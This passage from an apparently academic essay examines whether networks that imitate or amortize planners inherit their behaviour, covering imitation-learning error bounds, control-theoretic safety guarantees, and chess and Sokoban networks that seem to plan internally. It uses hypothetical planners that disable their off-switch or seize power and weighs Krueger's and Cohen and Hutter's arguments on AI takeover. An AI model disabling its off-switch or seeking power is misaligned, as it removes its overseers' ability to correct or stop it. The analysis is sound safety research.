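Once the copy takes an action the planner would not have taken, it may also reach states the planner never visited, where its training data are no guide and further mistakes are likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound, which goes back to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, a policy cloned with error rate ε can have a total loss over T steps that exceeds the expert's by as much as T²ε.

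This is consistent with the bound of Tε, which applies to the probability that the copy ever leaves the planner's path rather than to the number of mistakes. If the copy does leave, it can make a mistake at every remaining step, up to T of them, which adds the second factor of T. In our example, up to 5 per cent of episodes go wrong, with as many as 50 mistakes in each, for an average of at most 2.5 per episode.

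Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. In training it is always given the correct previous item, but in use it uses its own prediction, so one mistake can lead to more. If the learner has a 0.001 chance of a mistake on each item when the previous item is correct, their formula gives about 1.2 expected mistakes in a sequence of 50. If errors didn't spread, the number would be 0.05.

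The growth is slower when mistakes are easy to repair. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε, if ε is the error rate measured on the states the copy itself visits. A driver who drifts slightly out of lane can steer back, so u is small. But some actions can't be undone, and disabling an off-switch may be one of them.

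Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), reduces the copy's error rate in the states that the copy itself reaches. It first trains a copy on the expert's episodes, as in ordinary cloning. Then it runs the copy, labels each state the copy reaches with the action the expert would have taken, adds these examples to the data and trains a new copy on everything collected so far. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the copy's own mistakes lead to. One of the experts was a near-optimal planner for Super Mario Bros., so this is an early example of amortizing a planner with corrections.

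Compounding errors can make a copy less or more dangerous than the planner. Once it has drifted off the planner's path, the copy may fail to complete a harmful plan, or it may cause harm that the planner would have avoided. DAgger removes much of this uncertainty by making the copy match the planner in more situations, so if the planner is dangerous, the copy also reproduces its dangerous behaviour more closely.

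### A guarantee that doesn't depend on length

Foster and colleagues show that a copy's errors don't always grow with the square of the episode's length, which removes one reason to hope that copies would be bad at long plans, including dangerous ones. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training language models. This loss penalizes the copy more when it gave a lower probability to the expert's action.

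Instead of bounding the error on each step and then multiplying by the number of steps, they bound the probability of a disagreement anywhere in the episode. For a deterministic expert, this probability is the same whether one follows the expert's episodes or the copy's, so the analysis pays nothing for the change in the states visited. The result is that, except with a small probability q, the copy's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

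8R ln(2|Π|/q) / n

where n is the number of demonstrated episodes and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length T doesn't appear.

Suppose there are a million possible policies and we want the guarantee to hold with 99 per cent confidence. With 10,000 demonstrations, the probability of any event under the copy is within about 1.5 percentage points of its probability under the planner. If the planner disables its off-switch in 30 per cent of episodes, the copy would do so in 28.5 to 31.5 per cent, whether episodes last 50 steps or 5,000. If the planner seizes power in 0.5 per cent of episodes, the guarantee would not rule out a copy that never does unless there were more than about 30,000 demonstrations.

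Two conditions matter here. The first is that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most networks do. If each step had its own parameters, there would be far more policies to choose from, and ln|Π| would grow with T. The second is that the learner can represent the expert's policy. This is a natural assumption when one network copies another, but a doubtful one when a network copies a search in a single pass, since part of the amortization gap may then remain however much data there is. Foster and colleagues have some results for experts that the learner can't represent, but they mainly study experts that it can.

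Randomness in the expert's actions also makes cloning harder. With n demonstrations, the error then generally shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n. If reward can accumulate at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

Foster and colleagues cloned policies trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and varied the length of the task. With rewards rescaled for length, the copies did no worse on long tasks than on short ones, and did slightly better on long tasks in the Atari game. Results for text generation were similar but less clear. So copying a planner isn't safe just because its plans are long.

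### Keeping rare events rare

The bounds so far treat a rise in an event's probability from 30 to 31 per cent the same as a rise from almost zero to 1 per cent. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, argue that the second is much more worrying. People keep the chance of truly devastating events well below 1 per cent, so an event that almost never happens under a demonstrator may be rare for a very good reason. Cohen and colleagues look for an imitator that keeps such events unlikely, even in an environment that never restarts after a mistake.

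Their imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. At every step it updates the weights and keeps the leading models, with a parameter α determining how far down the ranking it goes. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any leading model gives it. Where the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose. It therefore acts on its own only to the extent that all the leading models agree.

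In a toy example, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients who quit if their preferences are ignored. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit.

Their theorem on rare events shows that as an event's probability under the demonstrator goes to zero, its probability under the imitator does too. But the bound on the imitator's probability shrinks extremely slowly, only like a power of the logarithm, and the constants are large. With two actions, 50 steps, a prior weight of 0.1 on the true demonstrator and α = 0.001, we calculate from their formula that the bound falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^−46,900. The theorem also applies only when the true demonstrator stays among the leading models, which could fail with a probability of up to 1 per cent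 at these settings. A smaller α reduces that risk but increases the constants and the number of requests for help.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be on the list of models, which they regard as unrealistic in many settings, and that they can't offer general guidance on choosing α. The result seems more valuable as proof that such a guarantee is possible than as a source of usable numbers.

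The theorem's guarantee is also meant for copies of safe demonstrators, which is what they mean by calling their imitator relatively "safe". If the demonstrator is a planner that disables its off-switch in 30 per cent of episodes, disabling it isn't a rare event, and the theorem doesn't rule out the imitator doing the same.

### Training on the objective itself

The policy discussed so far learned from a planner's actions. A policy trained with an objective-based loss can also learn to give an optimizer's answers without anyone running the optimizer.

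That loss is the map's average score over the context distribution. In each context, the score f(ŷ(x); x) can't be lower than the best possible one, f(y∗(x); x). The average loss is therefore as low as possible exactly when the map's answer is optimal in every context, apart from a set with probability zero. The average amortization gap is the amount by which the loss exceeds this minimum. So if the network is flexible enough, the contexts cover the whole distribution, and training finds the minimum, the map gives the optimizer's answer, or an equally good one, throughout the training distribution.

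When training stops short of the minimum, the average gap still limits how often the map can be badly wrong. The gap is never negative, so if its average is 0.001, it can exceed 0.1 in at most 1 per cent of contexts. This bound also allows terrible answers in rare contexts, because errors in one context out of 10,000 can leave the average almost unchanged.

Millidge claims that an amortized optimizer, even with unlimited computing power, only models the solutions in its data. In a footnote to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge concludes that if no solution in the dataset goes beyond a certain level of ability, better training won't produce one that does. The footnote gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI. No such book exists in the training data, so a perfect model of the data would produce what people today might imagine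 such a book to contain.

This seems right for a model trained to predict text, but it isn't right for a map trained on the objective, because there is no dataset of solutions to model. Training needs only a way to score answers, and it can favour an answer that nobody has written down.

Robot control has a recent example of training without solutions. Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, wanted networks that could replace a planner in four simulated tasks. They trained some networks to imitate the planner's solutions. They trained others by simulating the network's proposed actions and adjusting its parameters to lower the planner's own cost function, with penalties for breaking constraints. Both kinds used the same 130,000 sampled starting states. For their recurrent network, which produces a plan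 step by step, the success rates were:

| Task | Trained on the objective | Trained on the planner's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Chain of masses | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| Vehicle among obstacles | 96.9% | 82.8% |
| Robot arm | 91.3% | 0% |

The robot arm result looks dramatic, but has a simple explanation. All the starting states for the arm were at rest, so the imitating networks never saw how the planner would begin a plan from a moving state, which is what they had to do from the second step onwards. The other networks simulated their own motion and so trained on moving states as well. Clement and colleagues note this themselves and don't claim a general advantage. The important result for our question is that a network can match a planner's performance in most of these tasks without seeing a single one of its solutions. (The planner did help to select the starting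 states, since the researchers kept only those from which it could find a solution.)

The argument also applies when there is no original to copy. If the objective rewards a dangerous action in common training situations, good enough training will find that action, whether or not a planner has ever taken it.

### Plans the copy cannot finish

A copy can also inherit part of a dangerous behaviour. Paul Christiano's essay *Against mimicry* raises the problem of an imitator that copies the opening of a plan it can't finish. For example, a skilled driver overtaking on a narrow road pulls out, accelerates and returns to the lane before the oncoming car arrives. A copy may learn to pull out without learning the harder skill of judging the return, which makes it dangerous even though the original driver was safe.

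The same can happen with a plan that was dangerous from the start. Suppose a planner first disables its off-switch and then needs 39 more steps to gain control of some resource. If the copy gets each step right with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it disables the switch 98 per cent of the time but completes the plan only 45 per cent of the time. The copy is almost as dangerous as the planner if the concern is the disabled switch, but less than half as dangerous if the concern is control of the resource. It can also disable the switch and then start making mistakes partway through the plan, which the planner never did.

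The problem comes from training on the planner's actions one at a time, which counts copying the first step as correct whatever the copy does next. Objective-based training instead scores the policy on the results of its own episodes, so the value of starting a plan depends on how well the policy itself carries out the rest. If it usually fails, training will discourage it from starting. This is an advantage when the plan is harmless, but less clearly so when it is dangerous, because the same training also rewards the policy for learning to finish it.

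### Safety guarantees that don't survive copying

Control engineers have studied whether a copy of a planner known to be safe inherits that safety. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a sequence of actions over a limited number of steps, subject to constraints such as a maximum temperature. It carries out the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Under suitable assumptions, engineers can prove that the controller will always have a plan that satisfies the constraints, and that the system will settle at its target.

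A network trained to imitate the controller doesn't automatically keep these properties. In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026) point out that keeping approximation errors small is not generally enough to guarantee either of them. An optimal plan often runs right along a constraint, because performance is best there, so a slight error can make the system violate the constraint.

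Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, changed the planner before they copied it. They chose a maximum error η and tightened the planner's constraints so that it would remain safe even if each of its actions were disturbed by up to η. If the network's error stays below η, it counts as one such disturbance, so the planner's safety proof also covers the network.

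The hard part is showing that the error stays below η. For a simulated chemical reactor, the researchers set η = 0.0051 and trained a small network on 1.6 million of the controller's answers. They then ran the network from 34,980 random starting states and checked the error at every step. It stayed within the limit in 99.87 per cent of the runs. They concluded, with 99 per cent confidence, that the network is safe from at least 99 per cent of starting states. The process took about 500 hours on a desktop computer, but the network then answered in 3 milliseconds, compared with 0.71 seconds for the original controller. With an older way of designing the controller, the permitted error would have been at most 10^−41, which no network could achieve.

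The guarantee doesn't cover the remaining 1 per cent of starting states, just as the bounds on copying didn't cover rare events. Whether this gap matters depends on what the engineers tested. Hertneck and colleagues tested whole runs, so a run that passed was safe from start to finish. Wang and colleagues instead consider a test on single states. They note that a bound that fails on even a small set of states doesn't by itself prove safety in use, because a system that starts outside the set may later move into it.

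Their own condition uses the amortization gap directly. Let V be the cost of the best plan from the current state. If the network's plan satisfies the constraints everywhere in a region, and its cost exceeds V by no more than a small multiple of the squared distance to the target plus a constant β, then

V(next state) ≤ ρ V(current state) + β

for some ρ below 1. The cost shrinks until it is at most about β/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9 and β = 0.01, for example, it falls to 0.1 or less. With β = 0 the system reaches its target exactly, as it would under the planner. So the copy can keep a weaker version of the guarantee, in which the system ends up near the target, but only if the bound on the gap holds at every state in the region.

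Bounding the network's error at every state requires some knowledge of how the controller and the network behave between training points. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) derives such a bound from limits on how quickly their outputs can change as the state changes. If both change slowly and every state is close to a training example, the network can't be far wrong anywhere. The network then provably inherits the controller's guarantees without any statistical test. The method needs a large dataset, since the examples have to cover the whole region.

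Their method also shows how much the system itself contributes to compounding errors. Suppose a wrong action shifts the next state by at most s, and each step multiplies the difference between two states by at most L. After n steps, the shifts can add up to

s (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

For n = 50, the sum is about 10s if L is 0.9, 50s if L is 1, and about 1,164s if L is 1.1. The same network could therefore be a safe substitute for the planner in one machine and a dangerous one in another. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different family of controllers. There, the size of the network's error limits how far its path can stray from the original's, and the result is nearly but not exactly safe.

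These results show that approximate copying tends to preserve a planner's common behaviour, good or bad, but to lose the properties that depend on its never making a mistake. A safety guarantee must hold in every state, so a few errors in the wrong places can destroy it. The same errors hardly affect a dangerous habit that appears in 30 per cent of episodes, because that rate is an average.

Clement and colleagues recover the guarantee by checking the network's plans while it is in use. Without this check, their networks broke a constraint in 0.6 to 7.0 per cent of episodes. They added a filter that always keeps a safe backup plan. The filter simulates each plan the network proposes and accepts it only if it satisfies the constraints and scores at least as well as the backup on the objective, within a small tolerance. Otherwise it uses the backup. With the filter there were no violations,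 and in every task it accepted at least 97 per cent of proposals on average. The guarantee holds however bad the network is, but only if the simulation is accurate and there is a safe plan at the start. The filter also makes the system partly a direct optimizer again, because it compares two candidates by the objective before acting.

The copy also sometimes lacks a weakness of the original. When the researchers added errors of up to 1 milliradian to the robot arm's measured joint positions, and similarly small errors to the speeds, the planner's success rate fell by 49 percentage points. The unfiltered network kept its 91.3 per cent success rate with errors ten times as large.

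## Networks trained to copy game planners, and whether they plan themselves

Chess is well suited to measuring how closely a network can match a planner, because strong chess planners are freely available and every game has a clear result. Researchers have also examined the internals of chess networks to see how they choose moves. The method matters because a network that has only learned which moves tend to be good will probably reproduce a planner's dangerous behaviour in familiar situations and seldom elsewhere, while one that has learned to look ahead might also find dangerous actions that appear nowhere in its training data.

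### Copying Stockfish

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions they lead to. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of its play a network can reproduce without searching. They collected 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move. Their dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion of these estimates, which would take a single computer about 24 years to produce.

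The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters. Given a position and a move, it outputs a probability for each of 128 equal ranges of the chance of winning. A simple program plays by running the network on every legal move and picking the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

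Ruoss and colleagues entered this transformer in a tournament with Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's design. They also entered AlphaZero's and Leela's networks without the tree search. The table shows each player's Elo rating from the tournament and the share of 10,000 chess puzzles it solved completely. A lead of 400 Elo points means scoring about ten times as many game points as the opponent.

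| Player | How it picks a move | Elo | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | best predicted value among legal moves | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | search | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | one evaluation | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | best predicted value among legal moves | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full program | search, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
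| Leela, policy network only | one evaluation | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | best predicted value among legal moves | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full program | search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

The transformer would score about 9 per cent of the points against the Stockfish that supplied its training data, by the usual Elo formula. It takes 57 milliseconds per move, while Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds. Against people on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain that rating, because almost every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data, and only 1.3 per cent of the puzzle positions were in it.

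Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading much into comparisons between different programs, which vary in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive. Within each program, however, search makes a large difference. AlphaZero's policy network alone would score about 2 per cent against the full program, and Leela's about 4 per cent. In the exchange with Millidge, Turner claimed that AlphaZero was still extremely good without its tree search. That seems to overstate AlphaZero's strength, though it would be more accurate of Leela.

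The transformer isn't purely amortized either. It chooses the legal move with the highest predicted value, so it is a direct optimizer that looks one move ahead and uses a learned map to judge the result. Like any direct optimizer, it will tend to pick moves that its network overrates, since it compares about 30 of them. The researchers also trained small networks by behavioural cloning to output a move without comparing values. These clones solved 65.7 per cent of the puzzles in a smaller set, compared with 83.3 per cent for value-predicting networks of the same size. Part of the difference came from the amount of data, since each position supplies about 30 values but only one best move. With equal amounts of data, the clone was still about 250 Elo points weaker, perhaps because it never learns how good the other moves are. But Leela's policy network is purely amortized and plays at the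 transformer's level.

The argument about good copies assumed that the copy takes nearly the same actions as the planner, but in chess, a value-predicting network with 9 million parameters chose Stockfish's top move in only 63 per cent of test positions. At that rate, the bound that adds up errors over an episode is useless after three moves. The network still plays well because most positions have several moves of almost equal value, so choosing a different one loses little. The copy therefore matches the planner's results more closely than its actions. The argument about good copies is more robust than the bound suggests, since a copy that often disagrees with its planner could still disable an off-switch by a slightly different route.

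When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish ten times as long to judge each move, the copies' puzzle accuracy hardly changed, so the network and its training seem to limit accuracy. They can't say whether larger networks would close the gap with Stockfish. They think this kind of training is unlikely to produce sudden new abilities, because it needs a strong planner to copy and the copy probably won't do much better than the planner. This seems right for copies of a single strong planner, but it may not hold for copies of many weaker players. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, cite a transformer that outplayed every player in its training data by averaging out their mistakes.

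### Failing to finish a won game

The ChessBench transformer sometimes fails to win when it is overwhelmingly ahead. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. Ruoss and colleagues labelled all such moves with a winning chance of 100 per cent, so a mate in three has the same label as a mate in five. The top range of winning chances starts at about 99.2 per cent, so it also includes other very strong moves. The network chooses almost at random among the moves in this range. It also receives no record of its earlier moves, so it may start on one winning plan and switch to another on the next turn.

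Each of these moves is good by itself, but a longer game gives more chances for a mistake. If the network had a 1 per cent chance of throwing away the win on each move, it would win 97 per cent of the time when it needed three moves but only 55 per cent when it took 60. Ruoss and colleagues report that their network sometimes drew or even lost such games. They suggest this is one reason its Lichess rating was almost 600 points lower against other programs than against people, who tend to resign when they are losing badly. To remedy this, they had the planner, Stockfish, choose among the network's five best moves whenever the network predicted a winning chance above 99 per cent for all five and Stockfish confirmed this.

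The copy therefore has the planner's judgement of single moves without its persistence. This is encouraging for anyone who worries about machines that pursue a goal relentlessly, but it is partly an accident of labelling. Stockfish doesn't remember a plan from one move to the next either. It finishes the game because it searches again each time and ranks shorter mates higher. Whether a copy persists depends on whether its training data distinguish progress from delay. The network could have learned to favour shorter mates too if the researchers had lowered the label slightly for every extra move to checkmate and used narrow enough ranges near 100 per cent.

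### Unfamiliar boards

Mészáros and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to imitate Stockfish by behavioural cloning on ChessBench, then tested it in positions unlike any in its training data. Before training, they removed positions that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens. No external filter stopped the network from choosing illegal moves.

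The clone had learned the rules of chess well. It always moved legally in familiar test positions, and about 97 per cent of the time when a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game. Even on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks, it moved legally 90 per cent of the time. In unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves were four attempts to move a piece that was shielding its own king from check.

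The quality of its moves was less reliable. In unfamiliar puzzles it matched Stockfish's first choice 68 per cent of the time, almost as often as in familiar ones (71 per cent). On the less selective boards, the figure fell from 56 per cent in familiar positions to 30 per cent in those with extra pieces. With the crowd of knights it was 2 per cent, though this may be a poor measure of the clone's play, since White has so much material there that many different moves probably win.

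Whole games give clearer evidence. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between the clone and five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess, the clone finished third of six, 88 Elo above average. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting back row, it finished fifth, 110 below average. Both games have the same rules and goal, and Stockfish searches equally well in both, so the drop suggests the clone depends heavily on patterns from ordinary games. On Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest this is because human opponents also depend on familiar patterns and openings.

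They also tried Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The clone finished last, 350 points below the average. It won 31 of its 250 games as White. The researchers report that it won 76 of 250 as Black, and say it did better with Black's new goal than with the usual goal of checkmate. But the detailed results allow only 45 wins as Black, so 76 seems to be the total for both colours. Black also won about 61 per cent of the games between the Stockfish versions, so the clone may have done better with the new goal simply because Black is the better side.

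### Krueger's argument that copying a planner produces a planner

The tests on unfamiliar boards suggest that the clone lacks a general search procedure like Stockfish's. But Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, gives an argument that training on a planner's decisions should tend to produce one. On this argument, a flexible model that favours simple explanations and learns to imitate human decisions should end up approximating the process that generates those decisions, which includes planning. Because the approximation won't be exact, the model may contain a planner whose aims differ from the human's, and that planner might seek power for the usual instrumental reasons. Krueger presents this as a possibility, is very unsure how much it matters, and accepts that small mistakes in the copy may do little harm.

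Krueger gives the example of a person who plans only a certain distance ahead. A model trained to copy that person might learn a planner with no such limit, which is simpler to specify because a planner that adds up all future rewards doesn't need a rule for when to stop. For the same reason, if the person stops caring once they have enough of something, the model might learn to pursue ever more of it. The argument applies to any demonstrator whose decisions look like long-range planning, not only to people.

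The effect of this preference for simplicity depends on the data. If the unlimited planner takes 20 fewer bits to describe than the limited one, a learner that halves an explanation's initial weight for each extra bit will start out favouring the unlimited planner by about a million to one. But if the demonstrator repeatedly makes choices that the unlimited planner would be only half as likely to make as the limited one, each choice halves those odds. After 20 such choices the two explanations are equally likely, and further ones favour the limited planner, which is the correct explanation. A large dataset would therefore correct the error almost at once, provided that it contains such choices.

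A dataset is dangerous when the limited and unlimited planners would choose the same action in every situation it contains. If a demonstrator plans ten steps ahead, and every consequence in the training situations arrives within ten steps, the data don't show that its planning has a limit. The two copies would choose differently only later. For example, if one action gives a reward of 1 after three steps and another gives a reward of 5 after twenty, the limited planner takes the first and the unlimited one takes the second.

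### The reply from Cohen and Hutter

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) answers Krueger's argument and five others that imitators could be catastrophic. Cohen and Hutter first note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human.

They restate Krueger's argument that achieving something optimally is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would. On this argument, an imitator will find some human actions that are most simply described as optimal, and will then act optimally in similar contexts. Optimal action, it holds, typically involves taking control of humanity to ensure the result.

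Cohen and Hutter reject the middle step of this argument. They argue that an imitator has to explain its whole dataset, most of which shows ordinary human behaviour. A model that predicts human behaviour in most contexts and optimal behaviour in a few special ones is more complicated than a model that predicts human behaviour throughout. They also think the argument uses two incompatible ideas of competence. Careful human work may look optimal in the everyday sense, but it looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure a task succeeds. Even if a dangerous explanation is only a small change away from the right one, an advanced learner will probably make that change, because training selects for explanations that fit the data better.

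This reply is convincing for a network that imitates people and has plenty of varied data. It seems weaker against Krueger's own example, which needs only a planner that looks somewhat further ahead than the human did, not one that takes over the world. Such a planner could match the human in every training situation. A defender of Krueger could add that training changes a network gradually rather than selecting among finished explanations. Training might produce crude planning first and add the human limitations later, and the model could be dangerous in between.

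The reply is also weaker when the demonstrator is a machine. Cohen and Hutter say it is unclear how anyone could build a dataset made up entirely of optimal actions, because people can't generally recognize which actions are optimal. For chess, ChessBench comes close to being such a dataset. People played the games, but Stockfish supplied the labels, so the network has no ordinary human choices to fit, and fitting the whole dataset doesn't push it towards human restraint. Cohen and Hutter's opening observation doesn't help either if people have reason to fear the planner being copied.

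### Look-ahead inside Leela

Whether a network trained to copy a planner also plans depends partly on what happens inside it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) examined Leela's policy network with its external search switched off. The version studied is an amortized policy in the strict sense, because its developers trained it on the results of an earlier model's tree search. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of internal numbers, or activations, for each square of the board, so the researchers could examine what the network stores about a particular square.

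Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't, because simple rules of thumb are least likely to be enough in these positions. Each puzzle has a single best line of play. They number both players' moves together, so the third move is the one the player makes after the opponent replies.

In one experiment, researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and recorded the network's activations for the changed position. They then copied these activations, one square at a time, into the network as it processed the original position. Replacing the activations for most squares had little effect. But at the tenth layer, replacing those for the square where the third move would end reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. So the choice of the first move depends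 on information about a move two turns away.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between squares. The researchers also found that one of these heads often carries this information from the third move's square back to the first move's square, where it is needed. A single number controls this transfer, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero did at least as much damage as lowering the correct move's probability from 50 to 18 per cent. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move, and blocking them from using the third move's square had a similar effect in 60 per cent of puzzles.

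Finally, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a very simple model that predicts something from a network's activations, to identify the square of the third move. It was 92 per cent accurate on Leela, but the same type of probe was only 15 per cent accurate on a network with random parameters, so the information comes mostly from what Leela has learned and not from the probe.

There is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in these puzzles, but Jenner and colleagues chose unusual positions, difficult ones that Leela solves, and they don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. They also studied only one line of play per puzzle. Search requires comparing several lines, so looking ahead along one is not enough to count as search.

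*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined how far ahead chess networks look. In longer puzzles, probes recovered some information about the fifth and seventh moves. Accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was low but still above the level for a random network. The same attention head seemed to handle several of these future moves, which suggests a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each depth.

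Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, each of which Leela gave about an even chance. Altering the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines. But the effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

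These results are roughly consistent with Millidge's doubt that a network of fixed depth can do much search. Leela's 15 layers seem to perform a short look-ahead, and perhaps compare two lines of play, whereas the full program runs hundreds of simulations for a single move.

### Solutions that don't reach the output

Even when Leela's look-ahead finds the right move, the network doesn't always play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, passed the activations after each layer through the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, a middle or late layer gave the correct move but the final output gave a different one. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles, and almost half of them end in checkmate.

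The look-ahead seems to work normally in these puzzles. Repeating Jenner and colleagues' experiments on 8,648 of them gave similar but somewhat weaker results. In the last layers, however, the style of play shifts from attacking towards protecting the player's own king and limiting the opponent's threats. The solution involves giving up material in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 per cent of them the network plays a quiet move instead. The network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles when Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations after a late layer to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats.

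With the adjustment, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed in a general set of 10,000, but failed 129 it had previously solved. In ordinary play, the last layers raise the network's rating by over 1,000 points. Caution is usually right in chess, but the network seems to apply it even in the rare positions where it is wrong.

To check whether the planner was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave the correct move 93 per cent of the weight. The network would therefore have received the right answer if these positions had occurred in training, but they most likely never did. The amortization gap in these puzzles thus leaves the network more cautious than the planner it copies.

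### Planning without a planner to copy

In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push may make the puzzle impossible to solve. Several groups have studied networks that learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from rewards without a separate model of how its actions change the world. These networks are amortized policies, but they had no planner's solutions to copy. They are also recurrent, meaning they run the same layers repeatedly and carry information from one pass to the next.

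Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an internal plan that let them predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes moved in circles at the start, which gave it more passes to compute, and the researchers showed that training rewards this behavior. They also extended the trained network to much larger puzzles than any in its training.

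Bush, Chung and colleagues, including Krueger (2025), give evidence in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that a network of this type uses its internal plans to choose actions. When they altered a plan inside the network, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. They describe this as the first evidence from inside a model-free agent, rather than from its behaviour, that such agents can learn to plan.

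*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. Some of the network's activations record the direction in which it will push a box from each square. Its learned weights extend these records step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At an obstacle, the network produces negative values that spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over. This is a form of backtracking, which programmers often build into search algorithms. The weights also encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of the world model that its training never supplied.

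### How Krueger's argument fares

Leela learned from the results of a search and contains at least a short look-ahead, which gives some support to Krueger's first step. But the Sokoban networks learned only from rewards, and the evidence that they plan is, if anything, clearer. It seems that training tends to produce planning when planning helps with the task and the network has the capacity for it, whether the task is to imitate a planner or to solve the problem directly.

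The chess results don't show that a network trained to copy a limited planner learns an unlimited one. A transformer that had learned an unlimited version of Stockfish's search should play better than Stockfish, but the ChessBench transformer plays considerably worse. Leela's look-ahead fades after a few moves. One reason may be that a short horizon is simpler for these networks than an unlimited one. A program can look further ahead by repeating a loop, but a network that evaluates each position once needs more layers to look more steps ahead.

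A recurrent network has something like a loop, and the step from a limited planning horizon to a longer one could be small. The Sokoban results are the closest to what Krueger describes, since the researchers could apply the learned planning to puzzles larger than the training ones. But the network was still solving Sokoban, and none of this suggests that its goal had changed.

The evidence for Cohen and Hutter's reply is also mixed. They expect training to correct an explanation that fits the data poorly, but training can do this only where there are data. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's second-to-last layer was closer to the planner's answer than the final output in 77.5 per cent of forgotten puzzles. Training never corrected the output, presumably because the relevant positions were missing from the data. This error made the copy more cautious, whereas Krueger fears an error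 that would make it less cautious.

A fairly simple, direct test would be to train networks to copy a planner that looks five steps ahead in small mazes, and then place a larger reward twenty steps away. If the networks ignored it, they would have learned the planner's five-step limit along with its planning. Testing both one-pass and recurrent networks would show whether recurrent ones are more likely to lose the limit. Varying how often the training mazes contain distant rewards would show how much of this data the networks need to learn the limit.

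### What planning would change

If the copy doesn't plan, a safeguard that stops its usual behaviour will probably keep working. Tests are also more informative, because the network's behaviour in a type of situation doesn't depend on hidden planning. The greater risk in unfamiliar situations may be incompetence. The clone that Mészáros and colleagues tested still made legal moves on unfamiliar boards, but its moves got worse. A machine with the same weakness could keep running smoothly in conditions it handles badly, and people might not notice until something went wrong.

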